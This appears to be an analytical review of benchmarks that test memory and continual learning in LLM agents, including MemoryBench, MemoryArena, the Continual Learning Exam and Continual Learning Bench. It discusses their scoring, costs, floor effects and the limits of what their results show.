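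Comparing one shared store with two separate ones would test the explanation more directly. A later benchmark, *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), includes a control system that keeps personal and procedural memory separate and combines them only when a task arrives.

UNO, a method from Wang, Su and colleagues, some of whom also worked on MemoryBench, turns feedback into rules before using it. It would reduce the editor's complaint to two rules: use an accessible news style, and emphasize real-world impact. UNO groups similar cases and has the model predict the rules for each case without seeing the feedback. If the predictions are close, UNO trains a small set of added weights to improve the model's answers. If they aren't, the feedback may contain valuable information the model lacks, or it may be noise, and the model can't distinguish the two. In that case, UNO trains a critic to suggest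 revisions to a draft, so that doubtful feedback doesn't directly change how the model answers.

UNO outperformed retrieval and memory systems on MemoryBench. This gives some support to the idea that feedback needs its own treatment, but UNO also trains weights, so the result doesn't show how much the rules would help in a text store.

### Hours of processing

Ai and colleagues measured how long each system takes to store one training dialogue and to answer one test question. They ran Qwen3-8B on eight data-centre GPUs.

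| System | Seconds to store a dialogue | Seconds to answer a question |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | none | 0.5 to 2.3 |
| Keyword search, dialogues | 0.04 to 0.5 | 1.6 to 5.8 |
| Embedding search, dialogues | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.9 to 3.6 |
| A-MEM | 0.2 | 0.8 to 3.4 |
| Mem0 | 2.5 to 4.7 | 1.1 to 27.4 |
| MemoryOS | 15.2 to 21.3 | 0.7 to 3.2 |

*Ranges are across the four formats, or three for Mem0.*

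MemoryOS took more than 17 seconds per dialogue in three of the four formats. At 18 seconds each, handling 1,000 dialogues one at a time would take five hours, and a busy assistant could accumulate feedback faster than the system could process it.

Mem0 slowed down as its store grew. Its first LoCoMo conversation, with 19 sessions, took more than six minutes. While loading the scripts of *The Office*, it ran steadily at first but eventually needed more than 20 minutes for a single entry, and the researchers stopped it after 12 hours. The paper therefore has no Mem0 results for the open domain or for long inputs with short outputs. In another experiment, Mem0 spent over ten hours storing legal dialogues and then took about 22 minutes to answer each question, so the researchers abandoned that run too.

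These times are for the released code with its default settings, and better engineering might reduce them. They still matter to anyone choosing a system now, especially since the slowest systems were seldom the most accurate.

### Larger models and different users

Qwen3-8B is far smaller than the models behind commercial assistants, and Ai and colleagues turned off its extended reasoning. A stronger model might learn better from feedback. When they repeated the main experiment with Qwen3-32B, a retrieval baseline came first in all three domains, although A-MEM came within 0.1 points of it in law. With a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, tested only on law, keyword search over messages raised the score from 47.4 to 52.2, while the three memory systems scored within half a point of the model without memory.

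These checks make it less likely that the ranking is specific to one small model. But they don't include today's strongest models, and because they group tasks by domain, they don't show whether a larger model would also do best without memory on long outputs.

To check the simulated user, Ai and colleagues hired people to write feedback on 200 tasks, then asked nine annotators to compare it with the simulator's. The annotators found the two equally natural and preferred the simulated feedback overall 59% of the time. Keyword search over messages still ranked first on legal tasks when Mistral replaced Qwen as the simulated user. But in both comparisons, the feedback came from conscientious reviewers who knew the criteria. Ordinary users don't have a reference answer, and many leave without commenting.

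Simulated users also tend to be too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 customer-service tasks with an AI agent. The simulators were more cooperative than the people and gave more positive feedback. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), an agent's success rate on similar tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Neither study tested MemoryBench, but its simulated users also lean positive, with about 91% of their satisfaction ratings at 7, 8 or 9.

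The evidence that the feedback is useful is also weaker than it first appears. On a set of creative writing tasks, the model's score rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when it answered again with feedback in the prompt. But in the main experiment, the same model scored 6.7 on its first attempt at the test questions from that set, so the 5.3 may reflect unusually poor first answers.

Likes and copies were less informative than comments. On academic tasks, every retrieval baseline and memory system that stored liked or copied answers did worse than the model without memory. Fine-tuning on liked answers improved the score slightly, from 71.5 to 71.9. On legal tasks, keyword search over messages again did best with likes, scoring 50.2, compared with 46.4 for no memory. Ai and colleagues also added random errors to the satisfaction ratings on legal tasks. A-MEM and embedding search over dialogues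 got worse as the errors grew, while keyword search over dialogues declined only slightly.

### How the scores are combined

For three datasets, the language model DeepSeek-V3 merges several measures of quality into one score from 1 to 10. It receives the task, the answer, the reference and the separate measures, but no formula fixes how much weight each measure gets. The weighting matters when the measures rank systems differently. MemoryOS's science reports were easier to read but overlapped less with the published articles. On court judgments, the model without memory was the most accurate on prison sentences, and A-MEM was on fines. Court judgments make up about a third of the cases with short inputs and long outputs, so the narrow lead of the model without memory in that format depends partly on how DeepSeek-V3 weighted the measures. Ai and colleagues publish the separate measures, so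 readers can see where they differ, but this doesn't validate the merged score.

The rescaling brings in another choice. For a result $x$ on a dataset, the rescaled score is

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum come from all the systems' results on that dataset. Suppose the results run from 4 to 10. An answer with 7 gets 0.5, and a difference of one point counts as 0.17. If another system joins the comparison and one of its answers scores 1, the same 7 becomes 0.67 and a one-point difference counts as only 0.11. The order within the dataset stays the same, but the dataset now has less influence on the overall average, which can change the overall ranking.

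Ai and colleagues use the minimum and maximum from the first Qwen3-8B experiment to rescale scores in all later ones, and their published code includes these values. They also report z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a result lies from the dataset's average. In each of the four formats, the same system leads on both scales. In the open domain, embedding search over dialogues leads on the rescaled scores, 65.8 to 65.2, but the model without memory leads on z-scores.

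## Using earlier work in later work in MemoryArena and the Continual Learning Exam

MemoryArena (February 2026) and the Continual Learning Exam (October 2026) link their tasks, so an agent needs the results of earlier work to finish later work. For instance, an agent that buys a camera in one session may have to buy a lens that fits it in the next session. In MemoryBench, by contrast, no test task depends on another, so a system can ignore its memory and still write a good report.

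Developers have seldom tested memory in this way. *Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 52 memory systems and found that LoCoMo and LongMemEval made up 62% of benchmark uses. None of the systems' papers also reported results on tasks an agent has to carry out.

### Linked tasks in MemoryArena

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents MemoryArena, a set of 701 tasks with an average of about seven subtasks each. An agent does the subtasks in order, each in a separate session, and only its memory carries over between sessions. The memory starts empty for every task, so nothing the agent learns from one shopping task can help with another.

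| Kind of task | Tasks | Subtasks in each | What a later subtask depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 6 purchases | Features of the products already bought |
| Group travel | 270 | 5 to 9 itineraries | Other travellers' plans, such as a hotel that has to be rated higher than Rebecca's |
| Web search | 221 | 2 to 16 questions | Earlier findings, since each question adds a condition to the same search |
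| Mathematics | 40 | 2 to 16 questions | Results derived earlier in the same research paper |
| Physics | 20 | 2 to 12 questions | The same |

In one shopping task, the agent buys a television, then a compact soundbar, and then needs a wall mount. The instructions include the rule that a compact soundbar goes with an articulating mount, not a low-profile one, but they don't include which soundbar the agent bought. With the full history in its context window, GPT-5 mini chose an articulating mount. With keyword search over the history, the same model received the compatibility rules but not the record of the soundbar, and it bought a low-profile mount. That mistake fails the whole task because all six purchases have to be right.

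### Success and progress by type of memory

MemoryArena's success rate is the share of tasks an agent completes, and its progress score is the average share of subtasks the agent gets right. Shopping and travel tasks succeed only if every part is right. In the other three kinds of task, success depends only on the last subtask. Travel tasks also have a partial-credit score, which is the share of the travellers' requirements that the plans meet.

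All the systems in this table use GPT-5 mini. The memory systems are Letta, MIRIX, ReasoningBank and two versions of Mem0. The four retrieval systems range from keyword search to GraphRAG, which organizes the history as a graph.

| Kind of task | Full context | Memory systems, average | Retrieval systems, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1 / 58 | 0 / 41 | 0 / 54 |
| Group travel | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
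| Group travel, partial credit | 52 | 24 | 49 |
| Web search | 6 / 5 | 15 / 8 | 19 / 11 |
| Mathematics | 21 / 30 | 16 / 28 | 23 / 31 |
| Physics | 50 / 59 | 33 / 52 | 48 / 61 |

*Success / progress, in per cent.*

The memory systems did worse on average than the retrieval systems on every kind of task. They beat full context only on web search, where a task's record averages 122,000 tokens. Full context was also faster, taking 74 seconds per subtask while the memory systems took 99 to 133, but Chhikara and colleagues had found Mem0 much faster than full context on LoCoMo.

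He and colleagues report MemoryArena success rates of 9% to 20%, averaged over the five kinds of task. These results don't support one survey's claim that agent memory systems with near-perfect LoCoMo scores fall to 40–60% on MemoryArena. Some scores do fall in that range, but they are for shopping progress, partial credit on travel, or the 20 physics problems. The claim of near-perfect LoCoMo scores is also doubtful, since Mem0's own developers reported 67%. The two benchmarks are hard to compare anyway, because LoCoMo scores single questions, while a MemoryArena success can require dozens of correct choices.

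Even the 9–20% averages need careful interpretation, because they give 20 physics problems the same weight as 270 travel tasks. Physics accounts for almost two-thirds of the full-context agent's average, and a single physics problem changes any system's average by one percentage point.

The web search results have a different problem. Success is higher than progress, so agents often answered the last question correctly after getting most of the earlier ones wrong. They could do this because the last prompt contains the full original question. The earlier questions can also be too vague to have one right answer, so a memory that preserves the agent's guess may do more harm than one that loses it. One task begins by asking for a person whose first degree came from a different university than their later ones. The agent chose Barack Obama, kept that answer through every later condition, and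 gave it as the final answer with 95% confidence.

### Scores too low to rank memories

No system completed a single travel task. This is a floor effect, meaning the tasks were too hard for the success rate to distinguish good systems from bad ones. He and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the partial scores show how much the success rate leaves out.

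| Memory used with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Requirements met (%) | Itineraries fully right (%) | Groups fully right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 89 | 20 | 0 |
| MemoRAG, a retrieval system | 47 | 4 | 0 |
| Embedding search | 42 | 4 | 0 |
| Letta | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 12 | 0 | 0 |

An agent given the full context met seven times as many requirements as one using Mem0, but both had a success rate of zero. If a group has 20 requirements and an agent has an independent 50% chance of meeting each one, it would satisfy the whole group about once in a million attempts. With an 80% chance, it would do so about 1% of the time, so a large improvement in memory would barely change the success rate.

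Another experiment gives an idea of how much any memory could help. He et al. gave the full-context agent the correct results of all earlier subtasks and short notes on how to do the work.

| Kind of task | Success with the ordinary history (%) | Success with near-perfect notes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 1 | 2.6 |
| Group travel | 0 | 5 |
| Web search | 6 | 11 |
| Mathematics | 26 | 42 |

In shopping, near-perfect notes added 1.6 points, or two or three tasks out of 150, so many of the remaining failures must have causes other than memory. In one case, GPT-5 mini was supposed to buy the cheapest suitable face cream but chose the first match, at $19.99, without looking at another for $13.45, a mistake that better memory wouldn't have prevented. The notes made the most difference in mathematics, which makes it more useful for comparing memory systems, although it has only 40 problems.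 Part of the gain isn't due to memory, because the notes replaced the agent's earlier mistakes with correct answers.

Travel plans also get harder to complete as the chain of dependencies gets longer. With full context, the agent met 48% of requirements that didn't depend on anyone else's plan, but only 15% of those at the end of a chain of four, even when the earlier links were right. The information was in the prompt, so the agent failed to use it rather than to store it.

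### The August 2026 rerun

In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reran the benchmark with GPT-5 mini to compare four systems. One of the four is MemoryLake, which is made by the company they work for. The table gives the number of tasks each system completed.

| System | Mathematics (of 40) | Physics (of 20) | Web search (of 20) | Travel (of 30) | Shopping (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
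| MemoryLake | 9 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding search | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Full context | 5 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Every system again scored zero in travel. With 30 groups, a system that could complete one group in ten would still score zero about 4% of the time, so the zeros don't show that the systems are equally bad. In shopping, full context ranks first by a single task. MemoryLake's average success rate was 20.5%, compared with 13.6% for full context, but the difference is only nine more problems solved in mathematics, physics and web search, and one fewer shopping task. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the error margins overlap and don't claim a statistically significant win.

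The partial scores are more informative. On travel tasks, full context met 53% of the added requirements, embedding search 46%, MemoryLake 43% and Mem0 27%. The three systems that both studies tested rank in the same order as in the original results, which suggests that the ranking is real even though the zeros hide it. Shopping progress doesn't separate the top three systems, which scored within 0.4 points of one another and changed order on a smaller set of tasks. All four systems got between 24% and 30% of purchases right. Each purchase has five options, so an agent that found the products and picked at random would get about 20%.

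A system may also score zero for reasons unrelated to memory. Mem0's service rejects any entry above 100,000 tokens, and MemoryArena's software stores the whole record of a search as one entry. As a result, Mem0 never reached the last question of any web search task. After the researchers shortened the entries, a change they made for no other system, Mem0 completed three of the 20 tasks.

Neither study includes an agent with no memory, so the results allow comparisons between types of memory, where the scores are high enough, but can't show how much any of them helped.

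### Ladders of professional work

The Continual Learning Exam uses longer assignments, which involve real files and 19 simulated applications, such as email and a code repository. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 "ladders", each with five assignments from one job. An agent does all 120 ladders in a fixed order. Its weights are frozen, but whatever its harness has stored carries over between assignments and between ladders.

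In one ladder, the agent works for a team whose chip uses an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor design. At level 1, it lists the later bug fixes that affect the chip. It uses that list at level 2 to explain errors in a counter, and at level 3 it adapts the fixes to the old design and tests them. At level 4, it reviews the security of the patched design. At level 5, it reruns its earlier tests on an even older chip and writes up the known faults for customers.

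*Continual Learning Exam* distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that an agent can reuse. The examples here are illustrations based on the chip ladder.

| Kind | What carries over | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and skills | How to use a tool or follow a procedure | Running test programs on a simulated processor |
| Data dependency | Information and files from earlier work | The list of bug fixes from level 1 |
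| Strategy | Approaches that worked and mistakes to avoid | Measuring the team's own design before trusting a draft report |
| User context | A person's preferences | How much detail the team leader wants |
| Domain knowledge | The rules and conventions of a profession | How to cite the processor's specification |

Only the second kind resembles what LoCoMo tests. The first and third are mostly procedural memory, so the exam is broader than MemoryArena's shopping tasks, where an agent mainly has to remember what it bought.

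### All items right, or no next level

A separate agent grades each submission against a checklist that the tested agent never sees. The checklists average 27 items, rising from 19 at level 1 to 37 at level 5, and a submission passes only if every item is right. An agent that got each item right 97% of the time, independently, would pass a 27-item checklist only 44% of the time.

The grader's item-level errors compound in the same way. It agreed with human graders on 96.9% of individual items. If its errors were independent, it would agree with them on every item in only about 42% of levels of average size. Errors probably cluster, and many of them don't change the result, because a submission with several real faults still fails if the grader misses one. The grader is therefore likely right about more than 42% of whole levels, but item-level agreement doesn't establish how often it is right.

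An agent must pass each level to reach the next. If it fails one, the remaining levels in that ladder also count as failed. The researchers ran the exam twice with 17 combinations of model and harness. In the first run, an agent had one submission per level. In the second, an agent that failed a level was told which checklist categories it had got wrong and could revise its work once.

| Harness and model | Levels passed, one submission (%) | Levels passed, with a retry (%) | Ladders finished, with a retry (%) | Share of levels reached that it passed, with a retry (%) |
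|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 | 76 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 | 71 |
| Hermes-Agent, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 25.3 | 33.7 | 15.8 | 67 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 | 67 |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8 | 27.3 | 13.3 | 61 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 34 |

The last column is calculated from the published pass rates. Claude Code with Opus 5 had the best result, passing 286 of the 600 levels (47.7%). It reached only 378 levels, so it passed about three-quarters of those it attempted.

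The rule also leaves the least evidence at the later levels, where learning should matter most. Across the 17 combinations, the median number of ladders on which an agent attempted level 2 was 75, compared with 14 for level 5. One combination reached level 5 only twice and passed both times, so its pass rate there is 100%. In the run with a retry, the median pass rate among agents that reached a level rose from 55% at level 2 to 80% at level 5. This rise may not show improvement with experience, because the ladders that ended early had dropped out and the remaining ones probably suited the agent better. *Continual Learning Exam* gives the same warning.

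### What a retry measures

The second run raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 points. This gain mainly measures how well an agent corrects an assignment after someone points out its errors. A chip engineer who fixes a report after such comments has used feedback but may have learned nothing from the previous assignment.

The difference is hard to interpret even as a measure of how well an agent uses feedback, because a second attempt alone raises the chance of passing. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each attempt would pass 75% of the time if it had two independent attempts. A run that allowed a retry but gave no feedback would separate the effect of feedback from that of the extra attempt. The ladder rule magnifies both effects, since one extra pass at level 1 gives the agent a chance at four more levels.

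Some of the gain could still come from lessons that agents stored after feedback and used on later assignments, but the design can't separate this from the direct benefit of the retry. Random variation between the two runs also matters. DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenClaw passed fewer levels when it had a second chance, and with Hermes-Agent it passed one fewer level 1. An extra attempt shouldn't lower the pass rate, so either luck differed between the runs or the agents' stored notes misled them.

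Comparing harnesses doesn't isolate the effect of memory either. With the same six models and a retry, Hermes-Agent passed 28.2% of levels on average and OpenClaw passed 16.8%. But harnesses also differ in their prompts, tools and control code, and Hermes-Agent used almost twice as many tokens.

*Continual Learning Exam* acknowledges that wiping the harness's memory before each ladder would separately test what carries over between ladders, but it reports no such run. The published scores therefore show how much linked professional work an agent can complete, but not whether completing earlier ladders helped it with later ones.

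Even if the memory were wiped between ladders, it would be unclear what the agent learns within a ladder, because files and application records persist from level to level. In 88 of the 120 ladders, the instructions or checklists refer to files from earlier levels. An agent with no memory of level 1 might open the list of bug fixes and continue from there.

The exam already lets a tester start an agent at any level, with the earlier files supplied. If agents that had worked through levels 1 and 2 did better at level 3 than agents that started there, on the same ladders, that would be evidence that they had learned something beyond what is in the files. The difference would probably underestimate this learning, because people prepare the supplied files, which may be better than the agent's own work.

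## Improvement with experience in Continual Learning Bench and EBR-bench

Continual Learning Bench and EBR-bench, both from mid-2026, compare a system's scores with and without earlier experience. MemoryArena and the Continual Learning Exam don't make this comparison because they have no stateless run. Continual Learning Bench covers six kinds of work, from fixing software to playing poker, and EBR-bench has a model play one board game many times.

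### Six streams with something to discover

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, set three conditions for their tasks. A system has to start well below the maximum score because it lacks knowledge that it couldn't have picked up in training. The problems in a stream have to share some hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or the habits of an opponent. And early problems have to produce feedback that helps with later ones, such as error messages or failed tests. These conditions rule out stringing together problems from existing benchmarks, which are mostly unrelated, so that a strong model could do well on them without learning anything along the way. (The paper shortens its benchmark's name to CL-Bench, which is also the name of an unrelated benchmark.)

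| Domain | Problems in the stream | What a system can discover | Score for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including those silent at the moment | Overlap between the reported and true occupied frequencies |
| Software repair | 19 bugs in two Python projects | Where the core code is and how to run the tests | Share of a 40-step budget left after a successful fix |
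| Disease studies | 20 datasets from five studies of an invented disease | Which traits predict survival in every study | Improvement over predicting the study's average for everyone, in bits |
| Database | 40 questions | What the tables and columns mean | Share of a 15-query budget left after a right answer |
| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed strategy of each of three kinds of opponent | Profit, in big blinds (the larger forced bet) |
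| Sales | 12 yearly forecasts for a furniture retailer | Growth rates by product and city | 1 minus the relative error |

In the spectrum task, a transmitter can fall silent for long stretches. A system that uses only the current scan will report the transmitter's channel as free, while one that remembers earlier scans can mark it as occupied but inactive. In the sales task, the system is given one store's figures for the past year and must forecast demand at all three stores. The retailer's data warehouse discards older figures, so the system has to keep its own copies.

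Two of the paper's authors reviewed each task, and then two or three specialists in the field judged whether it was realistic, whether early steps produced reusable knowledge, and whether performance should improve measurably over the stream. The specialists spent an average of 2.14 hours per round of review. They read task descriptions but did not do the tasks, so their approval doesn't show how much a person would improve.

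The software task fits the first condition less well than the other tasks do. Its bugs come from tablib and tenacity, two open-source projects whose code models may have seen during training. GPT-5.4 with no memory scored about half the maximum on this task, compared with 14% on the database task, where the researchers had disguised the database's structure.

### Forty questions about one database

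The database holds Amazon product data and reviews for office products, electronics and musical instruments in ten tables. The researchers abbreviated the column names, so that price became "prc". They stored electronics prices in whole cents and the other prices in dollars, and gave the three product categories different sets of tables. They also added misleading columns, such as an outdated average rating that covers only 30% of the office products.

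A system gets no description of any of this. For each of the 40 questions it may run up to 15 exploratory queries before it answers. If it uses $q$ queries, its reward is

$$r = 1 - \frac{q}{15}$$

for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Question 8 asks how many verified purchases there are in electronics. A system that already knows the table is called "g2_reviews" and the column "vrf" can count them with one query, for a reward of 0.93. If it first has to find the table and the column, it might need three queries, for a reward of 0.80.

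That difference is small, so saved queries can't account for most of the systems' gains. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.16 in its stateless run and 0.38 with its full history. Averages that low mean many answers earned nothing, and Asawa and colleagues report that the stateless reward often fell to zero. Experience therefore helped mainly by turning wrong answers into right ones.

After question 20, the researchers change the database. They add a column of new electronics prices but keep the old one. They split the dates of musical-instrument reviews into separate year and month columns and erase 30% of the original timestamps. They also add "_legacy" to the name of one table, delete some of its rows and add a replacement table. A query for an electronics price that worked at question 10 will still run at question 30 but return the old price without an error. The system has to detect the change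 from the new columns or from feedback that its answers are wrong. Asawa and colleagues found that systems often held on to mistaken early beliefs despite such feedback.

### Reward, gain and the room left to improve

Continual Learning Bench calculates the gain separately for each problem $t$:

$$g_t = r_t^{\text{memory}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}$$

An easy problem raises both terms, so its easiness cancels out. But the six domains score in different units, and a system that starts near the maximum has little left to gain. The benchmark therefore divides the average gain by the room that the system had for improvement:

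$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\bar r^{\,\text{memory}} - \bar r^{\,\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\,\text{stateless}}}$$

A second measure compares each system with the same outside reference, which is the stateless score of GPT-5.4:

$$\text{normalised reward} = \frac{\bar r^{\,\text{memory}} - r_{\text{reference}}}{r_{\max} - r_{\text{reference}}}$$

Suppose the maximum is 1.0 and the reference is 0.5.

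| System | Stateless | With memory | Normalised gain | Normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 / 0.5 = 25% | 0.125 / 0.5 = +25% |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 25% | -0.1 / 0.5 = -20% |

Both systems achieved a quarter of their possible improvement, but B still does worse after learning than A did with no memory. The reward is the relevant measure for choosing an assistant, but researchers studying memory also need the gain.

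On the benchmark's disease studies, Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest gain of any system, 0.795, but also the lowest reward, -0.784. Its stateless run had scored -1.579, so its result was still poor even after the large gain.

The maximum is often out of reach. On the database task, it would take 40 correct answers without any queries. On the spectrum task, a system would have to report some channels from the first scan onward, before they start transmitting. A normalised gain of 25% is therefore more than 25% of the achievable improvement.

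### Results for twelve systems

Full context here means the whole stream, unless the history is too long for the context window. The notepad is a set of notes that the model rewrites each turn and receives again on the next. Mem0 retrieves ten memories at a time, and ACE updates a "playbook" of lessons after each problem. Claude Code and Codex, two commercial harnesses for coding agents, continue a single conversation and condense it as it grows.

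| System | Model | Normalised gain (%) | Normalised reward (%) | Cost of a run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 18.3 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 49.6 |
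| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 31.5 |
| Full context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 14.6 | 6.6 | 27.2 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 ± 3.0 | -0.2 ± 3.4 | 13.3 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 14.3 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 ± 3.8 | -5.6 ± 4.1 | 15.2 |

*Averages over the six domains. The margins are 95% confidence intervals from five runs; Codex has none because of its cost.*

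Every system gained on average, but more capable models didn't reliably gain more. Opus 4.7 gained less than Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash gained more than Gemini 3.1 Pro at half the cost.

The sales task strongly affects these averages. Based on the published totals, full context with Sonnet 4.6 had a normalised gain of 71% on sales, between 23% and 25% on each of the spectrum, software and database tasks, 7% on the disease studies and 3% in poker. The 12 sales forecasts therefore account for almost half of its average, although the benchmark has about 300 problems.

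### Does full context beat memory systems?

Asawa and colleagues conclude that it does. The fairest test is among systems that use the same model, and GPT-5.4 offers the widest choice.

| Domain | Full context | Mem0 | Notepad | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio spectrum | 38 | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Software repair | 7 | 27 | 6 | 18 |
| Disease studies | -2 | -3 | -48 | 13 |
| Database | 24 | 36 | 19 | 7 |
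| Poker | -4 | -2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sales | 57 | 42 | 53 | 13 |
| Average | 20.1 | 20.2 | 7.8 | 8.6 |

*Normalised gain in per cent with GPT-5.4, calculated from the published totals for each domain.*

Mem0 and full context performed equally well on average and cost almost exactly the same, but their results differed by task. Full context was clearly better on the spectrum task, perhaps because a report has to list every channel at once and Mem0 retrieves only ten memories. Mem0 did better on the database task, where one or two stored facts can be enough to answer a question. Its lead on software repair could be due to chance, since the result for full context varied widely between runs.

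Full context scores higher than Mem0 on normalised reward, 20.1% to 15.1%, but the intervals overlap. Part of the difference does not come from learning, because Mem0 also scored lower in its stateless runs on five of the six domains.

The evidence against notepads and ACE is stronger. ACE gained less than half as much as full context and cost more than three times as much. The notepad did worse than full context with both GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it did better by three points, which is within the margin of error.

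In poker, Sonnet 4.6 won 2.6 big blinds per hand in the stateless run but only 1.0 with its notepad. With full context, it did slightly better than in the stateless run. Opponents in this task change strategy, so a note that was right about one opponent may have hurt Sonnet's play against the next, but the published totals don't show which notes reduced its winnings.

The notepad's average gain with GPT-5.4 is low in large part because of its -48% on the disease studies. Without that domain, its gain would be 19.0%, compared with 24.4% for full context, 24.8% for Mem0 and 7.6% for ACE. The -48% depends on a single stateless run. The researchers ran each system five times with memory but only once without, reasoning that order can't matter to a system with no memory. But results can also vary for other reasons. With memory off, GPT-5.4's total on the disease studies ranged from 0.38 to 1.38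 across five harnesses, and the notepad happened to have the highest. If it had started from the same baseline as full context, its average gain over all six domains would have been about 12%.

Differences between the harnesses' prompts could explain some of that range. But the paper gives each gain the same margin of error as the corresponding reward, which leaves out any uncertainty in the baseline. The true intervals for gain are therefore wider than the published ones, and more of them overlap.

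Claude Code, which condenses old conversation instead of keeping all of it, had the largest gain on the database, 43.6%. According to the paper, no full-context system matched Claude Code's 65.1% on sales, but the paper's totals show 71% for full context with the same model.

### The first problem after a change

Several streams have drift built in. The poker opponent changes four times, for example, and the software stream moves from one project to the other after nine bugs. Asawa and colleagues use these switches to divide the normalised gain into two parts. Let $B$ be the first problem of each segment and $W$ all the other problems, with $f_B$ and $f_W$ their shares of the stream:

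$$\text{normalised gain} = \underbrace{f_B\,\frac{\bar r_B^{\,\text{memory}} - \bar r_B^{\,\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\,\text{stateless}}}}_{\text{stability}} + \underbrace{f_W\,\frac{\bar r_W^{\,\text{memory}} - \bar r_W^{\,\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\,\text{stateless}}}}_{\text{plasticity}}$$

A system has only its earlier experience to rely on for the first problem after a switch, so a positive value on that problem means the experience carried over. Chen and colleagues' stability score, by contrast, counts losses on other tasks and can't rise above zero.

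The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable system, although it adapted less well to new information. Full context and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so nearly all of their gain came after they received feedback within a segment.

This split rests on few observations. In poker, only four of the 120 hands come right after a change of opponent, and the result of any single hand depends largely on the cards. The plasticity term can also include the benefit of remembering an earlier opponent. If a system remembers a returning opponent but needs one hand to recognize the style of play, all the benefit from the second hand onwards counts as plasticity.

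One of the published stability scores also conflicts with the formula. The paper gives Opus 4.7 a stability of 13.5% on the spectrum task, which has three segments. By the formula, three scans out of 90 could contribute at most about 4%, even if each rose from its usual stateless score to a perfect one. The reported figure must therefore use a different scale or a finer division of the stream.

Two transcripts show how agents failed. In the sales task, an agent scored 0.945, decided it had overestimated sales of a bed frame in New York, and made its next five-year forecast flat. When that forecast scored 0.936, the agent switched to predicting growth of about 16% a year for the same bed frame, reacting to the latest result and ignoring the longer trend. In the disease studies, another agent encountered 28 patient groups whose defining traits were missing from the current dataset. It had seen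 those traits in earlier studies but concluded that the groups came from "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same survival estimates.

### What a positive gain leaves open

A positive gain shows that experience helped, but the improvement may come from looking up earlier observations. In the spectrum task, a system can improve a lot by listing every channel it has seen. In the sales task, files carry over from one forecast to the next, so a system can save old sales figures and the code that analyses them. The best systems gained the most in tasks like these, where keeping earlier observations helps a lot. Their gains were close to zero in poker, where a system has to infer a strategy from noisy results, and small in the disease studies, where it has to reconcile biased datasets and never learns its score.

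The streams are also short, from 12 to 120 problems, which favours full context because the history is more likely to fit in the window. An assistant that works in one codebase for a year would produce far more text. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that trains the weights, and their models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. Results on EBR-bench, which measures improvement in the same way, have changed considerably with later models.

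### A board game with notes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built EBR-bench around Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it, and it needs little spatial reasoning. A model plays the first five in-game days repeatedly and can complete up to 21 objectives in each playthrough. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

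Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck of 24 cards. Most setbacks cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the deck, and the in-game day ends when the deck runs out. The deck therefore serves as the player's health, remaining time and supply of actions, so a player who avoids fatigue gets more turns.

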